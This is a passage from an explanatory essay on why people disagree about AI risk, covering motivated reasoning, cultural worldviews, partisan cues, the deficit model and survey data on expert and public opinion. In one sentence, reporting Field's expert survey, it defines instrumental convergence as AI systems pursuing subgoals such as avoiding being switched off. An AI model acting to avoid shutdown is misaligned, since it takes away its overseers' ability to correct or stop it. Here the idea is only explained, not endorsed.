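The death-penalty experiment is harder to explain through trust, because the students rated a method lower when they disliked its result. Druckman and McGrath would count this as directional reasoning, because they think a reader who wants to be accurate judges a study's quality independently of the belief in question. Other Bayesians accept that an implausible result can be a reason to doubt the method. If a kitchen scale shows that an egg weighs two kilograms, the cook is right to suspect the scale. But this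 defence only works if the prior belief is well founded, and the students' beliefs about deterrence may not have been.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2021) applied the objection to claims about numerate and reflective people. Democrats and Republicans already hold different factual beliefs, so an experiment that compares the parties also compares those beliefs. In three studies, the researchers adjusted for participants' prior beliefs. Party still affected how people judged evidence, but there was no sign that it affected sophisticated thinkers more. Prior factual beliefs did have more influence on sophisticated thinkers. This could explain Kahan's result without group loyalty, because numerate people may check a table when its apparent answer contradicts what they think they know.

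### Telling the two apart

Even researchers who ask about beliefs and trust beforehand cannot measure everything that might make two people's judgements differ. A better method is to change people's motives at random and see whether their judgements change too.

Druckman and McGrath describe one such experiment, which used a 2007 American energy law. Participants read about the law with an endorsement from Democrats, an endorsement from Republicans, or no endorsement. The experimenters told some they would have to justify their position on the law, told others they would have to justify their party affiliation, and gave the rest neither instruction. Participants who did not have to justify their position supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. Those who had to justify their position ignored the endorsements. Because the experimenters assigned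 the instructions at random, differences in trust between the groups cannot explain this result. However, asking people to defend their party may also have encouraged them to side with it in their answers without changing their minds.

In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000), Cohen, Aronson and Steele tried to weaken the motive instead. They let some participants reaffirm a source of self-worth unrelated to the issue. Those participants were then more open to evidence against their own views, which suggests that part of the resistance came from a wish to protect their identity.

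Experimenters have also given people a stake by randomly assigning law students to represent the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated injury case. On average, the students' opinions of a fair settlement favoured their own client. The two groups should have started with the same beliefs, so the role must have made the difference. This is probably the clearest evidence that interests can distort judgement, and it did not involve political identity.

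### Who has a stake in AI risk

Some people have reasons to hope the danger from AI is small. A developer may earn a large salary from work that critics call dangerous, an investor would lose money if governments delayed new systems, and a heavy user might lose a tool he relies on. Other people have reasons to find the danger large. Someone who has left a career to work on AI safety, raised money to prevent a catastrophe or predicted one in public would have to admit a serious mistake if the danger turned out to be minor.

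Kahan's argument about social standing applies to both groups. One engineer's opinion about extinction will rarely change what her company builds, but it may affect how her colleagues treat her. The same is true of a sceptic at an AI safety organisation. People on either side can also easily build a case selectively, as Kunda described, because much of the debate is about systems that do not exist yet.

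None of this shows that either group is biased. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and people who think it is safe are more likely to build or invest in it, so their opinions would match their interests even if the interests had no effect. To test whether interests do affect opinions, researchers could follow people who apply for both kinds of job and see whether their opinions change after they start work. They could also give randomly chosen participants shares in an AI company before showing everyone the same evidence, much as the experimenters did with clients and law students.

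### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, how far they agreed with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks.

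Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. People's jobs may have shaped their opinions, or they may have chosen jobs that fit opinions they already held. The groups were also small, with at most about 10 safety researchers and 18 people from industry.

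Field instead favours the explanation that many sceptics do not know the research. Only 21% of the experts said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The scepticism may also have come first, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field did the survey while on an AI safety fellowship, which also supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample, and only about 10% of the people he emailed responded.

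In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each expert one of four passages and asked for their opinions on the nine statements before and after reading it. One was by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals. Another came from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older essay about dangerous technologies. The third was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. The comparison passage was a WIRED article that described a way to prevent the malicious use of AI and did not mention extinction or human-level AI.

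Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Overall, the experts became slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant, and the four passages had similar effects. Field suggests that experts may be defensive. He takes the small changes as support for his view that experts hold two stable worldviews, seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent.

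The experiment was too small to support this. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per passage. If their answers before and after reading correlated at 0.7, the smallest difference between a warning and the WIRED article that the survey had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Few short texts change people's answers that much. Experts' answers should also change less than the public's, since many experts will have seen the arguments before.

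The written comments are just as hard to interpret. One reader complained that the passage naively extended a trend from a graph, and that nobody with scientific training would do so. Taber and Lodge would have coded that as an attack on an unwelcome argument, but a good reviewer might write the same thing about a paper whose conclusion he liked. Field could have tested whether the conclusion mattered by giving other experts a passage that used the same kind of extrapolation to argue that AI will remain safe.

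### When it is fair to call a warning hype

People often dismiss an AI company's warning as hype. Druckman and McGrath point out that people's trust in a source depends partly on whether they suspect an ulterior motive, and AI companies have one. Warnings can double as advertising, as Carl suspected, and new regulations may hurt smaller competitors more. But a warning may also frighten customers or lead to restrictions that cost the company money. A source can gain credibility by saying the opposite of what its audience expects, so a reader who thinks companies would rather hide dangers has reason to take the warning more seriously. Reasonable people can disagree about which interest is stronger, so distrust of company warnings is not in itself a sign of motivated reasoning.

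The degree of distrust matters more. Distrusting the company may justify ignoring its warning, as Ben did. To become less worried, as Carl did, someone would need evidence that companies are more likely to issue warnings when there is no danger, and the fact that they profit from warnings doesn't show that. Distrust of the company is also no reason to dismiss results that independent researchers have reproduced.

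An experiment could show how much of the distrust is motivated. Researchers would first ask people how much they would trust a company's statement about the safety of its AI, without revealing what it said. They would then show each person a warning or a reassurance, chosen at random, and say, also at random, that the statement had helped the company raise money or had led it to delay a product. People who wanted to be accurate would trust either kind of statement more if it had delayed a product, while people who wanted a particular answer would find a reason to reject an unwelcome statement whatever its effect on the company.

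## Worldview and party, from 1982

Most people don't have a salary, investment or reputation that depends on whether AI is dangerous. They may still prefer one answer, because accepting that a danger is real often means blaming someone and restricting something. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people notice the dangers that fit the kind of society they want and overlook others. Johnson and Swedlow (2021) write in *Cultural Theory's Contributions to Risk Analysis* that the book surprised risk researchers, who had until then concentrated on individual psychology.

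### Choosing what to fear

Douglas classified ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on one another, and "grid" is how far rank, sex, age or family determines what each person may do. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, explains how the theory predicts people will respond to environmental dangers. Individualists, who expect people to fend for themselves, should dismiss warnings about industry because accepting them would lead to restrictions on business. Hierarchists, who respect rank, should also dismiss these warnings because they see them as attacks on the competence of the people in charge. Egalitarians blame industry for unjust inequality and should readily believe that it also does physical harm. For Douglas and Wildavsky, disputes about risk were therefore part of an "ongoing debate about the ideal society".

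The theory's prediction for AI is less clear. Many people who warn about AI accuse large companies, which should appeal to egalitarians and annoy individualists. But some warnings come from the heads of those companies, and losing control of AI would threaten the authority that hierarchists value. *Cultural Theory and Risk* presents the theory as an explanation of why some risks lead to disputes about blame and power while people tolerate others. The prediction for AI would then depend on whom people end up blaming.

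### Turning the theory into survey questions

Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, published the first survey tests in the early 1990s. He measured each worldview on a separate scale, so one person could score high on opposing ones. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998) gave this kind of questionnaire to 129 residents of Norwich, England, and could assign only 32% to a single worldview. The theory makes no definite prediction about someone who is both a hierarchist and an egalitarian.

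Cultural cognition is Kahan's name for the tendency to form beliefs about risk that match the values of one's group. His Cultural Cognition Project uses two scales that each run between opposites, so that everyone has exactly one position. The first runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, and agreeing that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights counts towards hierarchy. The second runs from individualism to communitarianism, and agreeing that the government interferes too much in everyday life counts towards individualism.

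People answer the items on each scale fairly consistently. Researchers measure this with Cronbach's alpha and usually want a value of at least 0.7. Kahan reports 0.84 for a six-item version of the first scale and 0.76 for the second.

### Knowing more and disagreeing more

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) used the scales to test the common explanation that the public is indifferent to climate change because people understand too little science. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and tested their knowledge of basic science and their skill with numbers. People with better scores were very slightly less worried (correlations of −0.05 for science and −0.09 for numeracy), although the explanation predicts that they would be more worried.

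Worldview made a far larger difference. The average risk rating was 3.15 among people in the top half of both the hierarchy and individualism scales, and 7.4 among people in the bottom half of both. This gap was larger than the one party and ideology alone would predict between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

People with better scores also disagreed more. Among egalitarian communitarians, higher scores went with slightly more concern (a correlation of 0.08), and among hierarchical individualists, they went with slightly less (−0.12). Kahan and colleagues found a similar widening for nuclear power. They proposed that knowledgeable people are better at defending their group's position, an explanation they later tested with the gun-ban table.

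But the widening is small. Even among hierarchical individualists, the scores account for only about 1.4% of the variation in concern. The researchers also showed no one evidence about climate change, so the survey cannot establish a worldview effect, which is a difference in how people with different values about authority, markets and equality respond to the same evidence.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), tested responses to a new technology. Kahan, Braman and colleagues questioned Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Worldview made little difference to the opinions of those who received no information, but among those who read a short, balanced account of possible risks and benefits, hierarchical individualists viewed nanotechnology more favourably than egalitarian communitarians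 did. If people respond to AI in the same way, even balanced information could divide them.

### How much worldview explains

*Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions* (Xue, Hine and colleagues, 2014) combined 67 results from 15,660 respondents. More egalitarian people saw more environmental risk (a correlation of 0.25), while more hierarchical and more individualistic people saw less (−0.18 and −0.17). The largest of these correlations accounts for about 6% of the variation in perceived risk, and Xue and colleagues call the effects "quite modest". The four-point gap in the 2012 survey looks much bigger partly because it compares only people at opposite corners of the map, and partly because climate change is unusually divisive in the United States.

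Researchers still disagree about what the scales measure. Johnson and Swedlow (2020), in *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other*, found that no set of questions consistently predicted Americans' risk judgements better than the others. Johnson, Swedlow and Mayorga (2020) could not get a good statistical fit, and found that Dake's fatalist statements, such as the claim that cooperating with others rarely works, clustered with Kahan's communitarian ones. In *Cultural worldviews and climate change*, 515 residents of Beijing responded to both sets, and their answers fitted Dake's four separate worldviews best.

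The scales also overlap with the opinions they are supposed to explain. Several of Kahan's individualism items measure whether people think the government regulates or interferes too much. People who think so will probably oppose new rules for AI companies, but this may only be the same opinion about regulation applied to a new case.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who also worked on the 2012 survey, had earlier studied why people fear some hazards more than others. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on qualities such as how new or controllable they seemed. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that most of these qualities could be combined into two broader ones. The first, dread, is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards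 that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood by scientists.

The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people judged it and the more they wanted the government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity was less closely related to perceived risk. In one comparison of 30 hazards, college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Experts, whose judgements were closer to the expected number of deaths, ranked it 20th.

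Slovic's finding and Kahan's can both be true. Dread helps explain why the average person fears nuclear power more than bicycles, while worldview helps explain why some people fear nuclear power more than others do. In the Norwich study, people's ratings of a hazard's qualities explained far more of the variation in perceived risk than their worldviews did. Marris and her colleagues noted that this comparison is uneven, because calling a technology catastrophic is almost the same as calling it risky.

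An AI system that escaped human control would score high on both of Slovic's qualities. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally more strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. This fits Slovic's account, although people who already want strict rules may also describe AI as more dangerous to justify them.

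### Disliking the remedy

People may reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in a 2014 article of that name. In one experiment, about 120 Americans read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, such as a carbon tax, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise by at least that much. When it relied on the free market and green technology, 55% did. The remedy made no difference to Democrats.

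Campbell and Kay found a similar reaction on the left in an experiment about violent burglaries. Supporters of gun control played down how common these burglaries were when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The climate figures come from a few dozen Republicans at most, so the true difference could be much smaller than 33 points. Readers may also have used the remedy to guess who was speaking. A Republican who saw a carbon tax might have suspected that the speaker was an activist and trusted the forecast less, much as Carl distrusted the insider's warning.

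In both Kahan's account and solution aversion, people resist acknowledging a danger when doing so would justify restrictions they dislike. Solution aversion is more specific because it also implies that the same people would be more willing to believe the same warning if it came with a different remedy. AI warnings come with many remedies, including a pause in development, a new federal agency and technical safety research. A libertarian who rejects a warning paired with a new agency might accept it if the remedy were private research.

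### How an issue becomes partisan

Worldviews change slowly, but parties can divide over an issue within a few years. One explanation is biased processing, in which supporters of different parties interpret the same information differently and so move apart as information accumulates. The other is elite cues, in which followers use the positions of party leaders or other prominent figures as a guide to their own.

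John Zaller developed the second explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people who follow politics closely hear more of what leaders say and mostly accept it from leaders who share their outlook. Attentive people in both parties move in the same direction when party leaders agree, and divide the most when leaders disagree. For example, well-informed liberals and conservatives both tended to support the Vietnam War early on, and they split after politicians did.

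Zaller's theory offers another explanation for the 2012 climate result. People who know a lot of science probably follow politics more closely, so they are more likely to know which side their party has taken. Consistent with this, Johnson and colleagues found that the cultural scales predicted risk judgements somewhat better among people with more political knowledge.

*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (August 2026) tested the two accounts against each other in a survey experiment that has not yet been peer reviewed. American adults read accurate information about a new vaccine, misinformation about it, or misinformation followed by a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made people think the vaccine was more harmful, with no significant difference between the parties. Corrections reduced this belief only when they came from leaders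 of the reader's own party, and these corrections worked about equally well for Democrats and Republicans.

This favours elite cues, but less decisively than it may seem. Unless the sample is very large, a study can miss a real difference between parties. A new vaccine may also be a poor test of biased processing. The Cultural Cognition Project holds that most scientific questions never divide people and that a few become signs of group membership. On that view, people have less reason to defend a position on an issue before their group has taken a side.

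It is also unclear whether people ignored the other party's leaders out of bias or because they thought them unreliable.

Elite cues also do not fully explain why Republicans changed their opinions about vaccines. *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions*, a related study, points out that Republican leaders' messages about vaccines were inconsistent, so their followers had no clear party line to copy.

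### Party gaps on AI

If leaders' cues matter most, opinion on AI should divide after party leaders do. Several surveys published in 2026 compare Democrats with Republicans. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, June 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9–13 October 2026. AP reported the October 2026 poll on the pace of AI. In the table, a positive gap means more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

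| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is risky for society (top two of five options) | 49% | 47% | +2 | Eom and colleagues |
| AI is beneficial for society (top two of five options) | 27% | 29% | −2 | Eom and colleagues |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | +13 | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | +16 | The Pulse of NH |
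| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | +16 | The Pulse of NH |
| Opposes a new data center in own community | 81% | 58% | +23 | The Pulse of NH |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about +25 | AP |
| Federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | +26 | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | +30 | The Pulse of NH |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the contrast between the first row and the larger gaps. If each party made up about 30% of the sample, the two-point gap on risk would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The ABC News poll put some questions to only half its sample, which would make the margin about 7 points for those questions. Even with that margin, the 16-point gap on extinction is clearly above zero.

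Still, these surveys don't show that the party gap grew from 2 points to 16 in a year, because they asked different questions. Even within the ABC News poll, the gaps in the table range from 13 to 30 points. People can also call AI "risky" and think it worthwhile, whereas calling it "bad" is an overall judgment. Before asking about risk, Eom and colleagues described AI using examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations, which may have made people think of everyday products. Measuring whether the parties have moved apart would require asking the same question in the same way at both dates.

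Some of the gaps probably come from older disagreements. The largest gap is on inequality, which Democrats and Republicans disagreed about long before ChatGPT. People who say the federal government is not doing enough about AI are also judging a Republican administration. In the 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favoured federal funding for AI research. General attitudes to government spending can therefore make Democrats look like the more pro-AI party.

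Some Republicans may also be taking cues from President Trump. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approve of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. But people who like Trump tend to approve of whatever he does, and a single poll cannot show whether he changed their minds about AI. More than half of Republicans say the government regulates AI too little, despite his opposition to new rules.

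Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans think their own party is better equipped to handle AI, according to AP. Supporters who doubt their party's competence have less reason to adopt its views, which may have limited partisan division so far.

### When a politician talks about AI

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what happens when a politician takes up AI. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three statements about automation and AI from a fictitious politician, and a control group read none. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two.

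In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

The researchers then offered people a choice of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement reduced this by 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic statement made no significant difference.

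The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than this result. The warning was the only kind of statement that did not measurably reduce willingness to sign, though an experiment of this size would usually miss a 2-point reduction. The evidence that the optimistic statement reduced willingness is also weak, because its *p*-value of 0.017 rises to about 0.05 after a simple correction for testing three statements. Only about 3% of respondents went on to sign a petition on the website, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read.

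Battiston and colleagues found that the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, while the other two statements raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. People therefore tended to move towards a statement that challenged their earlier view. The study also found no significant differences in response between left and right. With nanotechnology, by contrast, information divided people by worldview.

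Differences between the two experiments could explain this. The fictitious politician had no party, so readers had no elite cue to follow or resist. The statements were also about jobs, which matter to people on both sides, and did not mention extinction. Each statement combined a forecast with a policy, so the experiment cannot test solution aversion, which would require separating people's response to a danger from their response to its remedy.

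The effects on policy preferences had disappeared by the time the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later. The experiment also took place when parties said little about AI. Battiston and colleagues suggested that parties had little to gain from the issue because voters held moderate views. By October 2026, data centers had become a prominent subject in major American election campaigns.

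### Left and right on regulation

Two international studies published in 2026 seem to conflict on whether ideology affects views on regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that a person's left-right position affected neither support for regulation nor the kind of regulation preferred. Social Europe (2026) reports a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, begun in 2024, in which ideology was the strongest individual predictor of preferences about regulation. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right.

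Much of the difference comes from the questions asked. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation and had people choose between proposals, such as promoting innovation or ensuring safety. The survey in Social Europe asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers, and varied whether companies made more profit or created new jobs. Left and right have argued about workers and profits for more than a century, so an ideological gap on this question need not reflect disagreement about AI. Even in this survey, the effect on jobs mattered at least as much as ideology, and people across the political spectrum accepted looser rules when new jobs replaced the old ones.

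Lundgren and Tallberg's result may also hide differences within countries. Americans made up about a seventh of their sample, so a division in the United States could disappear in an average that includes China and India. Germany had already shown signs of a political division. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) found that support for legal requirements in a June 2023 German survey depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate.

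None of these surveys can show that political identity causes the differences. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, has registered an experiment that tries to vary identity directly. Participants reflect on their economic group, their cultural group or neither, then divide $100 among organisations that address different consequences of AI. With 600 to 800 participants, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in how two identity groups respond only if that difference is about half a standard deviation or more.

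## The deficit model and its alternatives, from 1985

In the 1980s many scientists thought people feared nuclear power or refused vaccines because they knew too little. Social scientists call this the deficit model. It attributes public disagreement with experts to a lack of information, without considering values or party, so supplying the information should resolve the disagreement. Applied to AI, the model implies that most of the disagreement about risk would disappear if someone explained the subject properly.

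### The Royal Society's report

Critics usually trace the deficit model to the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985). A group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer wrote the report for the society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The group argued that people need some understanding of science to vote, run companies and look after their health. It told scientists they had a duty to communicate with the public, and it asked for more science in schools and newspapers.

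Bodmer's group was more careful than its reputation suggests. It wrote that wider understanding would not "automatically lead to a consensus". It noticed that surveys had mostly measured attitudes to science and very rarely knowledge of it. It also asked for research on whether people used their knowledge when forming opinions on policy.

The deficit assumption is easier to see in what the group wrote about risk. It observed that some people seemed to want nuclear plants to carry no risk, yet accepted much lower safety standards in their cars. The group accepted that beliefs about large organisations and personal freedom might contribute, but attributed much of the inconsistency to ignorance of how risks compare. It also cited an American survey in which 90% of the people most interested in and best informed about science thought the benefits of research had outweighed the harms, compared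 with 66% of the least attentive. Knowing more may have made people approve of research, or people who already liked science may have read more about it.

A few years later, over a third of respondents in another survey said the Sun goes round the Earth. Jane Gregory, who studies science communication, writes that such results seemed to confirm what scientists already thought about the public. By 1993, improving public understanding of science was government policy in Britain.

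### The sheep farmers

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers there for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). Scientists and ministers had first told the farmers that the fallout would have no real effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep. Scientists predicted that the ban would last about three weeks, but at the end of that time the government extended it indefinitely. Some upland farms stayed under restrictions for 26 years, according to Nisbet's *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

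The scientists had used observations from the wrong kind of soil. In alkaline clay, caesium binds to the soil and plants can't take it up, so a lamb would eat contaminated grass only once. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so roots kept absorbing it and lambs kept eating contaminated grass. The scientists took about two years to find the mistake.

The farmers also had relevant knowledge, but nobody asked them for it. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would lose condition in pens and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead anyway, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

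Following official advice could also be expensive. The government let farmers sell contaminated lambs if they marked them, but marked lambs fetched very low prices. Scientists advised the farmers to wait, saying the contamination would soon fall. It did not, and those who waited lost their compensation because they had not sold in time. Many farmers also remembered the secrecy around a 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear site, which had spread caesium over much of the same area.

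Wynne concluded that people judge scientific advice partly by their experience of the institution that gives it. This is sound under Bayes' rule, because a forecaster who has been confidently wrong twice deserves less weight the third time, and farmers can recognize this without knowing soil chemistry. The study used interviews from one small community where the experts made an unusually visible mistake, so it cannot establish how often distrust of experts is deserved. It does show that distrust differs from ignorance, and that researchers who tested only the farmers' knowledge of radiation would have mistaken their distrust for ignorance.

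### The House of Lords report

A bigger failure of official advice turned this criticism into policy. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe despite BSE, or mad cow disease, but in March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's 2000 report on science and society opened with the damage BSE had done to confidence in scientific advice, according to Down To Earth's *Demystifying science*. The committee identified a "crisis of trust" and called for "a new mood for dialogue", according to Research Professional News' *Twenty years after influential Lords report*.

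The committee's alternative, now known as the dialogue model, is that experts and the public should exchange knowledge and concerns before decisions are made. Officials took it up quickly. The science minister and the head of Britain's largest medical charity wrote in the foreword to the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust's *Science and the Public* (2000) that most people agreed the deficit model was "less relevant today". Lord Jenkin, who opened the Lords debate on the committee's report, said that select committee reports very rarely met such enthusiasm (Hansard, 2001).

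Researchers had been comparing people's knowledge of science with their attitudes toward it since the late 1980s, but the mixed results had not settled whether the deficit model was wrong. Officials wanted to regain public confidence, and talking with people looked more promising than lecturing them. Some critics have since complained that officials still describe the public as deficient, now in trust instead of knowledge.

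Calling the loss of trust a "crisis" also makes it sound more general than it was. In 2026 the Royal Society revisited Bodmer's subject and reported that 87% of the British public trusts scientists who work for universities. Scientists in industry and government are trusted less. This matters for AI because many of the people who know the most advanced systems best work for companies.

### How much knowledge changes attitudes

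Allum, Sturgis and colleagues tested the model on a much larger scale in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008). They collected raw data from 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Each survey had questions about attitudes and a short science quiz, with true-or-false items such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves". For each survey, they estimated how well quiz scores predicted favourable attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education level, and then averaged the 499 estimates.

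The average correlation between knowledge of science and attitudes to it was 0.08, so someone one standard deviation above the mean in knowledge was, on average, 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science. If both measures follow a bell curve, we would expect a person who knows more than 84% of the population to be more favourable than 53% of it. The relationship is real, because it hardly varied between countries and remained when the researchers added 200 imaginary results of zero to their data, but it is too weak to explain why people disagree.

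The average hides large differences between subjects. General knowledge, such as knowing that the centre of the Earth is hot, predicted attitudes to science in general at 0.14, but had almost no relationship with attitudes to genetically modified food and a very slightly negative one with attitudes to environmental science. Knowledge of biology was a better predictor of attitudes to genetically modified food, at about 0.07 when the coefficients in the analysis are added together. What people know about the technology in question therefore seems to matter more than their general knowledge of science.

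Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with a 2018 survey of 144 countries and found a positive relationship between knowledge of science and attitudes towards it in all but one. These surveys cannot show that teaching people science would make them like it. The quizzes also measure whether people accept scientific claims, as well as whether they know them. In the United States, fewer than half of respondents agree that humans evolved from other species, but 72% answer correctly when the question begins "according to the theory of evolution". Many of those who don't agree with the original statement evidently know what scientists think but do not accept it.

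Two older British studies that Allum and colleagues review suggest that learning about a subject may make people surer of their opinions without determining whether they are for or against it. Evans and Durant (1995) found that better-informed people had more consistent opinions and were less favourable to research on human embryos. Martin and Tait (1992) found knowledgeable people at both extremes of opinion on agricultural biotechnology.

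### Why scientists still believe it

Molly Simis and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, gave several reasons why the model survives. Scientists learn to change their minds when they see data, and expect the same of everyone else. Few graduate science programmes teach anything about communication. In survey data, scientists with a low opinion of social science were more likely to hold the deficit view. The model also suits governments, which can pay for leaflets and school lessons much more easily than they can change how an institution treats people.

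Another reason is that scientists often meet people who are wrong about the facts, and can easily conclude that the error causes the disagreement. Field drew the same conclusion about AI experts who had not heard of instrumental convergence, although his data could also mean that their disagreement was the reason they had not heard of it.

### Do people who know more about AI worry more?

The classic deficit model assumed that experts approve of a technology and the public fears it. But some experts are warning about AI, so knowing more could make people more or less worried, depending on what they learn and from whom.

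Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) compared countries and ran six further studies for *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. People who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. They were also more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to need a human mind. Their views on how capable, ethical or dangerous AI is did not explain the difference. This contradicts the usual deficit prediction, but people who are willing to use a chatbot may still fear what later AI systems will do.

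At least in older American data, people who have heard more about AI worry about it less. In August 2023 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, found that 47% of Americans who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, against 58% of those who had heard a little. But both figures had risen by more than 15 points since December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, a period in which the country as a whole heard more about AI. A comparison between people at one moment is therefore a poor guide to what will happen as everyone learns more.

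Differences in the kind of knowledge probably explain most of the inconsistency. Understanding how a language model works makes it seem somewhat less magical, using one every day makes it familiar, and reading about AI safety introduces people to arguments that AI is dangerous. People also choose what they learn, so only an experiment that randomly assigned them to courses on these different subjects could separate the effect of the learning from the effect of the choice. Recent message trials come close to this, but only for very short texts.

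### Where experts and the public disagree

In April 2025 Pew published a comparison of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among the authors and speakers at AI conferences. It surveyed both groups in the second half of 2024.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
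| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned that people get inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |

The public and AI experts differ widely on AI's benefits and its effect on jobs, but hold similar views on false information, elections and regulation. If the public's worry came from general ignorance of AI, the two groups should differ on every question. Instead, people seem to agree with experts about several dangers but doubt that they will share in the gains. AI experts may have good reason to expect better medicine, but they have no special knowledge of whether a warehouse worker will keep her job. They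 may also expect to benefit from AI themselves.

Differences among the experts support the same conclusion. In Pew's survey, 63% of the male experts but only 36% of the female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. These men and women attend the same conferences, yet the 27-point gap between them is more than half as large as the gap between experts and the public.

The public appears less informed than experts about at least one matter, the speed of change. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, reported in 2025 that the public tended to expect slower progress than the panel did. Telling people what experts expect might therefore make them think AI will arrive sooner and be more useful, which could raise or lower their overall worry.

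### When information does work

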